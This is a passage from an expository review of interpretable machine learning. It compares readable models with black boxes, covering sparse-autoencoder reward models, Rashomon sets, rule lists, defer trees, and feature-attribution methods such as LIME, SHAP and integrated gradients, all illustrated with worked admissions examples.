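Movva and colleagues, who developed the feature method, compared the two methods using the ten strongest features and the ten strongest principles in each of five data sets. With length and the other items on the same list held constant, 43 of the 50 features predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles missed LMArena's preference for unsafe answers. However, 21 of them still predicted choices when combined with the features, so they did add some information.

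Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, also had a language model propose properties of the answers, phrased as yes-or-no statements. Preference models built on these properties performed as well as or better than models built on properties that experts chose. So finding the concepts may no longer require experts.

### Reward models with a readable last step

Explaining past choices is easier than scoring new answers well enough to train a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues built a reward model for this purpose with a sparse autoencoder inside it. They kept the lower half of a language model's layers, attached a trained autoencoder and computed the reward as

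r = Σ wᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ its weight. The largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. A conventional reward model with 7.5 billion parameters scored 71.8. Smaller versions of the readable design scored 62.5 and 64.2. The readable last step had no obvious cost in accuracy, although the models differed in other ways that could mask a small one.

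The weights also give people some control over the scores. When Zhang and colleagues increased the weight of one safety-related feature, the scores of safe answers to safety questions rose while other scores hardly changed. But up to 192 features can contribute to a single score, so a full explanation is far longer than one with four features.

In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) used just ten named concepts, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The concepts' weights depend on the prompt, so correctness can count for more in a factual question than in a request for a poem. A network sets those weights, so the last step is only partly readable. Laguna and colleagues did not compare the model with a black box, so the loss in accuracy is unknown.

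ArmoRM, an earlier reward model that also combines scores on several named objectives, scored 66.5 on RewardBench 2 in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Its named objectives did not make its internal activity simple. *reward-lens* (2026) looked for six concepts, including agreement, formality and hedging, as directions in the activity of two reward models. In the conventional model, the direction for agreement had an alignment of 0.34 with the direction that raises the reward, where 1 is a perfect match. In the other, ArmoRM, no concept's alignment exceeded 0.08.

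A sparse autoencoder can also explain an existing reward function. *IR³* (2026) adds a penalty to the usual objective for reconstruction errors that would change the reward. This makes the autoencoder learn mainly features that affect the reward, and the method then lists how much each feature raised or lowered it.

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) give the clearest measurement of how much accuracy is lost by using readable features, in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. They predicted the choices of three language models acting as judges on 27,734 pairs of answers. A sparse autoencoder like that of Movva and colleagues produced 32 features, 18 of which had descriptions that passed a check. Its features predicted the judges' choices with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.66. Features from a neural network trained on the choices themselves reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most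 six of 32 had descriptions that passed. Depending on the judge, the more readable features achieved only 35 to 47 percent of the other features' improvement over chance (an AUC of 0.5).

This gap is larger than the average for human choices, possibly because noise hides more of the difference between models when they predict what people choose. People's choices are harder to predict, even for a black box. The neural network also received the prompts as input, so it had more information as well as more ways to combine it.

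### From text to concept

All of these explanations depend on the names of the concepts, which often fit loosely. Across the seven data sets, Movva and colleagues' descriptions of their autoencoder features had an average correlation of only 0.33 with the features' values. Even a perfect description would score below 1, because the checking model could only answer "first", "second" or "neither", but at 0.33 the descriptions could still be quite inaccurate. Movva and colleagues recommend treating a description as a starting point and reading examples with a range of feature values.

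The reward model of Zhang and colleagues has a feature named "ethical considerations" that raises an answer's score. Their three sample texts for it include a warning about asking for sensitive information by email, but also a routine offer to answer further questions. If an answer scored well because of this feature, the stated reason could be ethics when the answer had only ended politely.

A feature's plausible name can also be consistently wrong. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026) trained an autoencoder on good and bad attempts at reasoning problems and found features that separated the two well. The features mostly reflected whether the solution was finished, though they seemed to capture the quality of the reasoning. Three simple signs, including length and a boxed final answer, separated good attempts from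 bad with an AUC of 0.70.

The two-stage design shows which scores determined a decision and how much each one counted, but not how the network got those scores from the text. If an applicant disputes a low leadership score, an officer can reread the essay and correct the score, just as a radiologist can correct a model that missed a bone spur. That would settle the applicant's case, but nobody would know why the network got the score wrong or which other essays it had scored too low for the same reason.

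## When interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes

Once every case is a row of named features, whether scored by a network or typed in by a clerk, a model still has to combine them. The statistician Leo Breiman thought that the most accurate way to combine them is usually too complicated to follow. "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors", he wrote in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, after the old principle that simpler is better.

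### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

Breiman's evidence came from decision trees. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest builds 50 or 100 trees, each with some randomness, and combines their votes. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

The random forest's advantage over a single decision tree varied a great deal in Breiman's results. On a diabetes data set, the tree got 25.3 percent of new cases wrong and the forest 24.2 percent. On a data set of letters, each described by 16 measurements, the tree got 12.4 percent wrong and the forest 3.4 percent. Diabetes is hard to predict from a few measurements, while it is usually clear which letter is on the page.

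In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about data with meaningful features, where she says complex and simple models often show no significant difference in performance. She also argues that interpretability can improve accuracy. In her work predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data, but interpretable results helped the team find and correct faults in the data, which improved the predictions much more.

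In her 2025 reply to Breiman, Rudin adds that he had compared black boxes with weak simple models. These were plain linear formulas and trees grown by CART, a 1984 program. CART picks the question that looks best at the first step, does the same within each branch, and never goes back to change its first choice. Suppose an officer admits applicants whose two test scores are both high or both low. Neither score alone helps predict her decision, so CART has no good first question, yet a tree with three questions reproduces her rule exactly.

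Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scoring models, made a similar objection to Breiman in 2001. In his data, all the models with 27 to 36 features did equally well on new cases, and a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm for noisy data in tables.

### Why noise leaves room for simple models

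Rudin's explanation builds on an observation of Breiman's. Choosing five features out of 30 gives about 140,000 possible formulas, and many of them usually come within 1 percent of the best one's error. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same death. He used it to criticize statisticians who read too much into the one formula they had fitted. Rudin uses it to challenge Breiman's dilemma, because if a great many models are about equally good, some of them are probably simple.

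The Rashomon set is the set of all models in a class that predict almost as well as the best one. In the notation of Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, it contains every model f for which

L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ,

where L is the share of training cases that a model gets wrong, f̂ is the best model in the class and θ is the tolerance. With θ = 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best.

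Noise makes this set larger because it shrinks the differences in error between models. Suppose one model is wrong about 10 percent of cases and another about 12 percent, and random noise then flips a fifth of the labels. The better model's error rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26 percent, and the other's rises to 27.2 percent, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.2. In general, flipping a share ρ of the labels multiplies every gap by 1 − 2ρ, so more models fall within any fixed tolerance of the best model's error.

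Semenova and colleagues describe a longer route from noise to simple models, which also depends on what analysts do:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. In the example, the variance for the better model rises from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19. With 1,000 cases, the typical chance error in its measured error rate grows from 0.9 to 1.4 points.
2. Performance on the training cases therefore becomes a worse guide to performance on new ones, and a complex model has more ways to fit accidents.
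3. The analyst notices this when testing on held-out cases, and switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are nearly as good as the best, so an even simpler one may be among them.

The researchers prove that noise raises the variance, and give a mathematical bound that supports the claim that higher variance worsens performance on new cases. In experiments with decision trees, the best depth fell as they added noise. They also show on 19 data sets that good models make up a larger share of simpler model classes, and prove this for decision trees under certain assumptions.

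*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric argument for why having many good models can mean that some of them are simple. Each model is a point, and the distance between two models measures how much their predictions differ. The argument assumes that every complex model has a simple one within distance δ. If the Rashomon set has room for four non-overlapping balls of radius δ, each ball contains at least one simple model, so the set contains at least four.

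The argument assumes that there is enough noise to make the set large and that some simple models come close to complex ones. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) therefore calls a large Rashomon set a certificate that simple, accurate models exist, but only "under suitable assumptions". The argument depends heavily on the assumption about closeness. A weighted sum of two test scores is far from the rule of the officer who wants both scores high or both low, and adding noise to her decisions would not bring it closer. A small tree is close to her rule, so whether the assumption holds depends on which simple models one allows.

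Rudin exempts images and language from the argument because the answers in those domains contain little noise. But the closeness assumption can fail in those domains even when the answers are noisy. Admissions officers' ratings of essays are noisy, for example, yet no known short formula comes close to a network that recognises leadership in raw text.

The argument also does not guarantee a small surrogate for an existing black box. A black box normally gives the same answer for the same input, so its outputs are a noise-free target even if the outcomes it was built to predict are noisy. A short rule list may therefore predict who will repay a loan as accurately as the black box and still disagree with it about many borrowers.

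### Trees, curves and scorecards

The strongest readable models for tables come in a few forms. A rule list is a series of if-then rules, of which the first that fits decides the case. Rudin's best-known example predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
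- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found this list by minimising

(share of training cases wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, each additional rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Similar programs find trees, penalizing the number of leaves instead of the number of rules. Unlike CART, they score the whole tree at once. They avoid trying every candidate by proving that large groups of them cannot contain the best tree.

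The list was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida, as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use and that takes more than 130 factors into account. This shows that a secret model was no better than a public one. It doesn't show that black boxes are unnecessary, though it is often cited as evidence of that, because COMPAS is a poor example of a complex model. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand, and that its documentation suggests it would be readable if the company published it.

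An additive model uses a separate curve to turn each feature into a score, then adds up the scores. It can represent a risk of arrest that falls with age and then levels off, which a linear formula cannot. A person can check each curve separately because the effect of one feature does not depend on the others. Some versions, such as the Explainable Boosting Machine, can also include chosen pairs of features, but this gives people more to read.

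A scorecard is a weighted sum whose weights are small whole numbers. Rudin describes one that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. It adds a point for being aged 18 to 24 at release, a point for any earlier arrest under a local ordinance, and up to two points for the number of earlier arrests. It subtracts a point for being 40 or older. A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1 percent. Risks range from 11.9 percent for a score of −1 to 95.3 percent for a score of 4. Doctors have used hand-made scorecards for decades, but a program chose the features and points for this one. This is difficult because rounding the weights of an ordinary formula tends to make it inaccurate.

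These models take more work to build. Finding the best tree or scorecard is computationally hard in the worst case, though CORELS needed less than a minute for the Florida data. Someone who knows the field also has to choose the features and decide what counts as readable. Rudin and colleagues report that users are rarely satisfied with the first readable model they get, because they can see its flaws. They propose computing the whole Rashomon set and letting people browse it. For one set of Florida arrest data, a program listed the 1,365 best small trees, and a user could pick one that fits what she knows about the subject or treats groups more equally.

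### How large the gap is

Rudin and colleagues illustrate their case with loan data that the credit scoring company FICO released for a competition in 2018. The task was to predict from 23 features whether a borrower would default. The organisers asked entrants to explain black boxes because they believed no readable model would be accurate enough. But seven kinds of model, including boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network, had accuracies between 69.7 and 73.8 percent, and a readable additive model was the most accurate. A tree with only seven leaves reached about 72 percent.

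The models were similarly accurate but relied on different features. When the researchers scrambled one feature, an external estimate of the borrower's risk, the boosted trees' error measure rose by 18 percent and the additive model's by 1 percent. So the additive model fully explains its own predictions but not those of the boosted trees, and another readable model might reject the same borrower for a different reason.

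One data set cannot show how common this is. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a broader comparison by researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp. On each of 90 data sets with yes-or-no answers, they compared the best readable model (a tree, a rule list or a weighted sum with at most seven elements) with the best black box. According to the article, a readable model could have been used without losing accuracy on almost 70 percent of the data sets. But in the study's own results, the best black box was more accurate on 69 percent. The gap was small on most data sets, but the black box was far ahead on a few, and the readable model was far ahead on a few others.

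Parts of the design favoured the black boxes. The researchers chose the best model of each kind by its score on the test cases, and they had more black boxes to choose from, so some of the small gaps may be due to luck. They also left out additive models and optimised trees, which are interpretable, but they left out boosted trees too, which are among the strongest black boxes for tabular data. The pattern of the gaps gives some support to the Rashomon argument. The gaps tended to be smaller where more of the data was irrelevant to the answer, which the researchers treat as a kind of noise, and larger where a straight line could not separate the two answers.

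*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods with each other on 216 data sets, but did not test any black boxes. On the 137 data sets that required predicting a number, the choice of method mattered a great deal. Explainable Boosting Machines did best, closely followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula. Linear models were among the worst, so a comparison that uses them as the only readable method can overstate how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model. On the 79 data sets with yes-or-no answers, most methods performed about equally well.

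Optimised trees did less well in the benchmark than Rudin's argument would suggest. They were much smaller than ordinary trees, but ordinary trees were slightly more accurate and took about a hundredth of the time to train. Billa and colleagues limited the ordinary trees to six levels of questions and gave each method at most 300 seconds for the final training, so longer searches might have done better.

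Rudin's own group has also published cases where black boxes are more accurate. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) compared single optimised trees with XGBoost, which adds up many trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The single tree came within two percentage points of XGBoost's accuracy on 11 of the 17 data sets in the main table. It was only 0.6 points behind on the FICO loans but 5.2 points behind on a wine data set. Small gaps also matter more when errors are rare. On a phishing data set, the tree was 95.3 percent accurate and XGBoost 97.3 percent, so the tree made about three-quarters more errors.

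All these comparisons test a model on new cases from the same source as its training data. A model's users may work in another hospital or another decade. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, show when such a change favours a linear model. Suppose that a flexible model has learned a linear pattern, which still holds in the new setting, and a nonlinear pattern g, of which only a fraction a survives. The linear model misses the surviving part, which adds a²‖g‖² to its squared error. The flexible model overshoots by the part that has gone, which adds (1 − a)²‖g‖² to its own. The difference is

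(1 − 2a)‖g‖²,

so the linear model is more accurate whenever less than half of the nonlinear pattern survives. This proves that a gap measured in the laboratory can reverse in use, but not that it often does. Linear patterns can break down as well, and a nonlinear pattern that holds everywhere is a good reason to use a flexible model.

### Small trees that pass on the hard cases

When a black box is more accurate, it may be needed for only some cases. Heile and colleagues' Multistage Defer Trees use a series of small trees. Each leaf either makes a prediction or passes the case to the next tree, and the last tree can pass it to a black box. In one example, two trees with 13 leaves in total handle most cases, and three leaves of the second tree pass the rest to XGBoost.

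Training begins with an ordinary black box, and then finds the tree that minimises

errors + η × (cases deferred) + τ × (number of splits),

where η is the price of deferring a case and τ the price of making the tree longer. Suppose 100 training cases reach a leaf. The leaf's best single answer would be wrong 12 times, and the black box is wrong 5 times. If η is 0.05, deferring costs 5 + 100 × 0.05 = 10, which is less than 12, so the leaf defers. If η is 0.1, deferring costs 15, and the leaf answers for itself.

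The next tree handles the deferred cases. It would have little data and tend to overfit if it were trained on those alone, so the method keeps all the cases and gives less weight to those further from the deferred region. It also retrains the black box with the new weights. The process stops when no deferred cases remain, when their number stops falling, or when it reaches a set number of trees.

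The table gives percent accuracy on new cases for eight of the 17 data sets. The defer trees could send at most a quarter of the cases to XGBoost.

| Data set | Single tree | Defer trees with XGBoost | XGBoost alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO loans | 70.5 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| Adult | 86.0 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| California | 88.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| Phishing | 95.3 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| Spambase | 92.5 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
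| Magic | 85.4 | 87.6 | 88.5 |
| Wine | 83.4 | 87.9 | 88.6 |
| Rl | 76.1 | 79.7 | 82.8 |

On California and Phishing, the combination closed almost all of the gap while using the black box for no more than a quarter of cases, but on Rl it closed only about half. On each of the study's 25 data sets, the method came within two points of XGBoost once it could defer about 40 percent of cases. The other hybrids tested had to defer most cases to do the same.

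When the trees decide a case, a person can follow the whole computation, which usually takes only a few questions. When they defer a case, she can see why they passed it on but not how the black box decided it. Mistakes also tend to be most likely in deferred cases. Heile and colleagues found that the black box's error rate on these could be more than ten times the simple model's error rate on the cases it kept. An applicant with an unusual file would thus be more likely to get a wrong decision and would have no readable reason for it.

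A model can also give everybody part of an explanation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, add a black-box correction to an additive model. A predicted income of $150,000 might consist of $40,000 for a doctorate, $80,000 for a degree in computer science, $20,000 for working in California and $10,000 that the black box adds for the combination of features. Training penalises the correction to keep it small. The paper reports accuracy close to that of black boxes, and measures readability by the share of the explained variation that the additive part accounts for alone. But that share is an average, and the correction could still decide the outcome for a person near a cut-off.

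### Who decides what is interpretable?

So far, "readable" has meant that a model belongs to a certain type and is small. Researchers chose those types largely by their own judgment. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, point out that even the standard examples are readable for different reasons: linear models because the formula has a simple form, and trees because they divide the cases into simple regions. Billa and colleagues counted the nodes of trees and the terms of formulas but did not compare the two counts, because no common scale exists.

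Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, built models for two public policy tasks and surveyed users about them. The models predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year and which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. The survey asked 168 people who worked in education about the student models and 168 who worked in real estate about the housing models. Each person saw one readable model (a tree or a linear formula) and one black box, with or without a feature attribution for the case at hand. Everyone also saw a description of each model and a ranking of its most important features.

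The participants had to predict the model's answer for one student or house, and name the feature that had the most influence on its predictions overall. On average, they did no better with the readable models than with the black boxes, and they rated the readable models as more confusing. When they saw a decision tree, many named the feature in its first question as the most important, which was often wrong. Bell and colleagues suggest that the additional detail overloaded people, and that the black boxes had an advantage because they showed less.

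Whether readability conflicted with accuracy depended on the task and the measure. In overall accuracy, the best readable model and the best black box were within about a percentage point of each other on both tasks. But tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so it mattered more how many of the quarter ranked highest were in fact expensive. For the best black box, 85 percent were, compared with 78 percent for the best readable model. On the student task, both reached 77 percent on the corresponding measure.

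The survey is good evidence that people do not necessarily understand a formula or a tree when they see it, but weaker evidence that they understood the black boxes equally well. Participants spent about ten minutes on the whole survey and did each task only once per model, and some misread the question about the most important feature as a question about the particular student or house they were shown. An official who used a model every day would have time to learn a short tree, but she could never work through a forest by hand.

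People can also predict a model's answer without understanding the model. A teacher may correctly guess that the model will predict failure for a student with many absences and past failures, just because her experience with students leads her to expect the same. To tell whether people understand the model, researchers would have to test them on cases where its answer goes against common sense.

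## How feature attribution works and what it recovers

An applicant rated by a black box can still ask for a post-hoc explanation. Feature attribution, one of the most widely used kinds, divides the model's output for her among the features in her file. This is easy when each feature has a separate effect, but interactions produce points that belong to no single feature. Suppose a model of an admissions officer gives 2 points for good grades, 3 for a good test score and 4 more for having both. An applicant with both scores 9, and there is no obvious way to divide the extra 4 points between grades and test score.

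Three well-known methods are LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. LIME and SHAP only require running the model on altered inputs, so they work with any model. Integrated gradients also requires computing how steeply the output changes with each feature, which is easy for a neural network.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a small surrogate to a model's behaviour around one case. It takes the model, the case, and a way of splitting the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of an essay or patches of a photograph. The method has four steps:

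1. Make several thousand copies of the case, each with a random selection of parts removed. In a photograph, removed patches turn grey.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight that depends on how close it is to the original.
4. Pick at most K parts, perhaps ten, and fit a weighted sum of them to the recorded outputs.

The result is a list of up to K parts with a number for each. If f is the model, z a copy and D(z) its distance from the original, the fitted sum g is the one that minimises

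Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(z)²/σ²).

The hidden choice is σ, the width of the neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues measure the distance between texts by the angle between their lists of words. A copy with half its words removed then counts 25 percent as much as the original if σ is 0.25, and 86 percent as much if σ is 0.75.

In the admissions model, the applicant's file has only four possible copies, which score 9 with good grades and a good test, 2 with good grades alone, 3 with a good test alone and 0 with neither. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum is −1 + 4 × grades + 5 × test. If σ is so small that the copy with neither feature hardly counts, the sum becomes −4 + 6 × grades + 7 × test. Both sums are reasonable descriptions, because losing her good grades would lower this applicant's score by 6 points, but good grades add only 4 points on average over applicants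 with and without a good test.

How LIME splits a case into parts also limits what it can find. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tone, no list of patches can explain why. They also warn that a model may be so irregular, even close to the case, that no weighted sum describes it well. A user can check for this by measuring how well the sum reproduces the model's outputs on the copies.

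In tests on readable models that used at most ten words per review, LIME found more than 90 percent of those words on average. The researchers also applied it to a black-box model that classified newsgroup posts as Christian or atheist with 94 percent accuracy. One explanation included the word "Posting", which came from the message headers. It appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were atheist. On web pages about the same two subjects, the model was only 57 percent accurate.

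### Shapley values and SHAP

A Shapley value is a feature's average added contribution over all orders of adding the features. The idea comes from game theory, where it is a way to divide what a group earns among its members. For the applicant who scores 9, there are two orders:

| Order | Grades add | Test adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades, then test | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Test, then grades | 6 | 3 | 9 |
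| Average | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Whichever feature comes second gets the 4-point bonus. Each comes second in half of the orders, so on average each gets half of the bonus. Grades therefore get 2 + 2 points, and the test gets 3 + 2. The same method would split a bonus that required three features into thirds.

With more features, it is easier to go through subsets than orders. If F is the set of all features and v(S) the model's output when only the features in S are present, the value for feature i is

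φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For grades, the formula gives ½ × 2 + ½ × 6, or 4.

The formula does not specify what it means for a feature to be absent. Most models need a value for every feature, and the table uses a bad result for an absent one, but other choices are possible. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which averages the model's output over the values that the absent features might have. Suppose half of all applicants have good grades and half have a good test result, independently of each other. The average score is then 3.5, and it rises to 5.5 if we know only that the grades are good and to 6 if we know only that the test result is good.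 The attributions become 2.5 for grades and 3 for the test, which add up to the 5.5 points by which this applicant's score exceeds the average.

When features are related, SHAP values also depend on whether that relationship is used to fill in absent features. Suppose a model gives 1 point for good grades and uses nothing else, and half of the applicants have good grades and come from an elite school while the other half have neither. Knowing the school then reveals the grades. If SHAP uses this relationship to fill in absent grades, the school gets half of the credit even though the model doesn't use it. Otherwise, the grades get all of the credit. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the relationship between features, but offer the assumption that features are independent as a simplification that makes the values easier to estimate.

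SHAP values usually have to be estimated because 30 features already have more than a billion subsets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted sum, just as LIME does, but with different weights. With M features in total, a subset of size s counts

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)],

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten features, a subset of one or nine counts 70 times as much as a subset of five. The empty and full subsets have infinite weight, which forces the fitted sum to match the model exactly in both cases. For the admissions model in the table, the sum must therefore equal 0 with neither feature and 9 with both. The remaining two subsets suggest 2 for grades and 3 for the test. That leaves 4 points over, and the smallest squared error comes from dividing them equally, which again gives 4 and 5.

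Lundberg and Lee argue for these values mainly on the grounds that no other way of assigning one number per feature meets three conditions. The numbers must add up to the output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes and the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. But only one set of values meets the conditions once the meaning of "absent" is fixed, and different meanings can give different values, so the 4 and 5 in the table and the later 2.5 and 3 all satisfy them.

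### Integrated gradients

The gradient for a feature is how fast the output changes as that feature increases slightly. By itself, it is a poor measure of how much the feature contributes to the output. Suppose an essay's leadership score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the leadership experience it describes goes from zero to one year, then stays at 1. For an applicant with two years, the gradient is zero because slightly more experience wouldn't change her score, even though her whole score comes from her experience.

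Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this problem by averaging gradients between the case and a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any signal. Their method, integrated gradients, changes the baseline into the case in small equal steps, computes the gradient for every feature at each step, and multiplies each feature's average gradient by the total change in that feature. If x is the case and b the baseline, the attribution of feature i is

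(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. In the leadership example, with a baseline of no experience, the gradient is 1 for the first year and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by two years gives 1, the full score.

The same method works for the admissions model if grades and test vary smoothly from 0 to 1 and its formula is 2 × grades + 3 × test + 4 × grades × test. As the inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for grades rises steadily from 2 to 6 and the gradient for the test from 3 to 7. Their averages are 4 and 5, the same as the Shapley values.

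Integrated gradients and Shapley values sometimes disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model that outputs the lower of two numbers, as when an officer judges an applicant by her worse result. For results of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the worse result, because that result is the lower one all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values assign half to each, because neither result raises the output until the other is present. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer "somewhat subjective".

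The choice of baseline affects every attribution. If the baseline for the admissions model is an applicant with good grades and a poor test, the grades do not change along the path, so they get zero and the test gets 7. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture as the baseline. But xᵢ − bᵢ is then zero for every black pixel, so a black stethoscope gets no credit even if the network recognises doctors by it. For text, they replace the numbers that represent each word with zeros, which corresponds to no actual text.

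Integrated gradients usually needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations, whereas going through the features of a 100-by-100 image in a single order takes 10,000 runs of the model. Its original mathematical justification was that only this method meets certain conditions, but other researchers found counterexamples, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023). The paper gives four sets of conditions that, within a class of methods, only integrated gradients meets.

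### What the numbers recover

If a model is a sum of one-feature effects, SHAP and integrated gradients recover each effect exactly. Without the 4-point bonus, good grades would add 2 and a good test 3 in any order and along any path. For a weighted sum of independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. If each test point is worth 0.1 and the average test result is 60, a result of 80 has an attribution of 2. The guarantee doesn't extend to a probability calculated from the sum, because the conversion introduces interactions. Attribution is also least needed for additive models, because a person can usually read the effects directly from them.

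With interactions, what remains exact is the total. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call a method complete if its attributions always add up to

f(x) − E[f(X)],

the difference between the output for the case and the average output over the baseline. SHAP usually takes its baseline from the training data, while integrated gradients usually takes a single input. Both are complete. LIME is not, since its first sum for the admissions model comes to −1 + 4 + 5, or 8, for an applicant who scores 9.

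Completeness lets researchers add up the attributions of related features. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicted whether a molecule would be active against a biological target. Bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46 percent of one molecule's score, and all other pairs for −3 percent. But completeness constrains only the total, so attributions of 9 and 0 for the admissions model would satisfy it as well as 4 and 5.

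Attributions are often most useful for finding inputs that the model should not be using. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest x-rays, following the design of recently published systems. In one of their data sets, the positive x-rays came from scientific articles and websites and the negative ones from a single US hospital, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals.

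Maps of the image regions that contributed most to the predictions often highlighted the markers that label the patient's left or right side, which lie outside the lungs and differed in style between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped these markers between positive and negative images. Markers typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 and markers typical of negative images lowered them, in both cases by more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

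The swap was necessary because attribution methods can highlight features a model has not learned to use. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found that five methods, including integrated gradients, gave a watermark almost as much importance when it had been useless in training for telling cats from dogs as when it had been useful.

### Turning explanations into predictors

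How much of a model do its attributions capture as a whole? Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured this by building a new predictor from the explanations alone. Adding up each person's own SHAP values would prove nothing, because completeness guarantees that they return the model's output however the credit is divided. Selbæk and Hammer therefore converted the attributions into curves:

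1. Compute attributions for a sample of the training cases.
2. For each feature, sort these cases by the feature's value, divide them into 20 groups, and average the feature's attributions within each group. Joining the averages gives a curve.
3. For a new case, read each feature's contribution from its curve and add them up, with a constant to set the overall level.

No step fits the curves to the outcomes, so a good score has to come from the explanations. When the researchers shuffled the values along each SHAP curve, the predictor matched the black box's predictions less closely than a constant would.

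The study used 13 data sets and four kinds of black box, including random forests and neural networks. Partial dependence, the other explanation method in the table, sets one feature to a given value in every case and averages the model's outputs. R² is the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that a predictor reproduces.

| Predictor | AUC for the outcome | R² with the black box |
|---|---|---|
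| Black box | 0.917 | – |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 | – |
| Built from SHAP | 0.895 | 0.798 |
| Built from partial dependence | 0.890 | 0.702 |
| Weighted sum of the raw features | 0.883 | – |
| Built from LIME | 0.845 | 0.540 |

The SHAP predictor kept about 95 percent of the black box's improvement over guessing and was nearly level with the readable additive model. LIME did worse partly because its numbers were too small. Rescaling its curves to fit the black box raised its R² to 0.762, compared with 0.823 for SHAP.

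Selbæk and Hammer think these results weigh somewhat against Rudin's advice to use readable models for important decisions, because a user can keep the black box's accuracy and still get an explanation almost as informative as the additive model. But the SHAP predictor misses a fifth of the variation in the black box's outputs, even though it predicts the outcomes nearly as well. The additive model's AUC is 0.017 lower than the black box's, but it explains each of its own predictions completely. The black box's extra 0.017 comes mainly from interactions, which the curves cannot show. The curves are also averages, so the test does not establish that any one applicant's attributions are right.

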